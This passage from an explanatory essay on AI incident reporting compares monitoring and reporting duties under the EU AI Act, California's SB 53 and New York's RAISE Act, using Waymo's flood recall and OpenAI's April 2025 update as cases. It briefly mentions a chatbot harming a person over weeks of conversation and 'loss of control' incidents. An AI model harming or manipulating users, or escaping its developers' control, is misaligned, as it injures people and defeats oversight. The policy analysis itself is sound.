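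Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The relevant rules will apply from December 2027 at the earliest. This monitoring could reveal a slow decline in performance at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data. But a plan has to specify what to measure. OpenAI was collecting plenty of data in April 2025, and the data from its trial was misleading.

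Under Article 73, providers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. They normally have 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The provider first has to establish that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. This is easy when a car hits someone but difficult when a person makes a bad decision after weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

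California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only a few severe kinds of incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" one, which may not cover a hazard that nobody foresaw. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

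Even the shorter deadline is long for a popular product. At 100 cases a day, 300 people would be harmed in 72 hours and 1,500 in 15 days. A report also does not stop a system by itself. It mainly helps other developers and regulators look for the same fault elsewhere, and for them detail matters more than speed.

Waymo's recall report describes the fault precisely. On faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. Other companies could test their own cars for this fault, but the report leaves the field for the cause empty, so they cannot tell which part of the software to examine.

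Public registers contain less detail. The entry for the Atlanta flood in OECD's *Waymo Suspends Driverless Car Services in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that attributes the incident to the system's inability to cope with hazardous weather. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* covers the November flood from press reports alone, with no document from a regulator. Such entries can help researchers find incidents, but they do not explain how to prevent the next one. Under SB 53, California is to publish anonymous, aggregated yearly summaries of the reports it receives, which could leave out the details that another developer would need.

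OpenAI published a much fuller account, although none of these laws required it to. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found too little detail in the company's first statement, compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. Other developers can learn from it which tests were missing and why the trial results misled the company. Even if the European, Californian and New York rules had all been in force that April, they would probably not have required a report on the update unless somebody had been seriously harmed.
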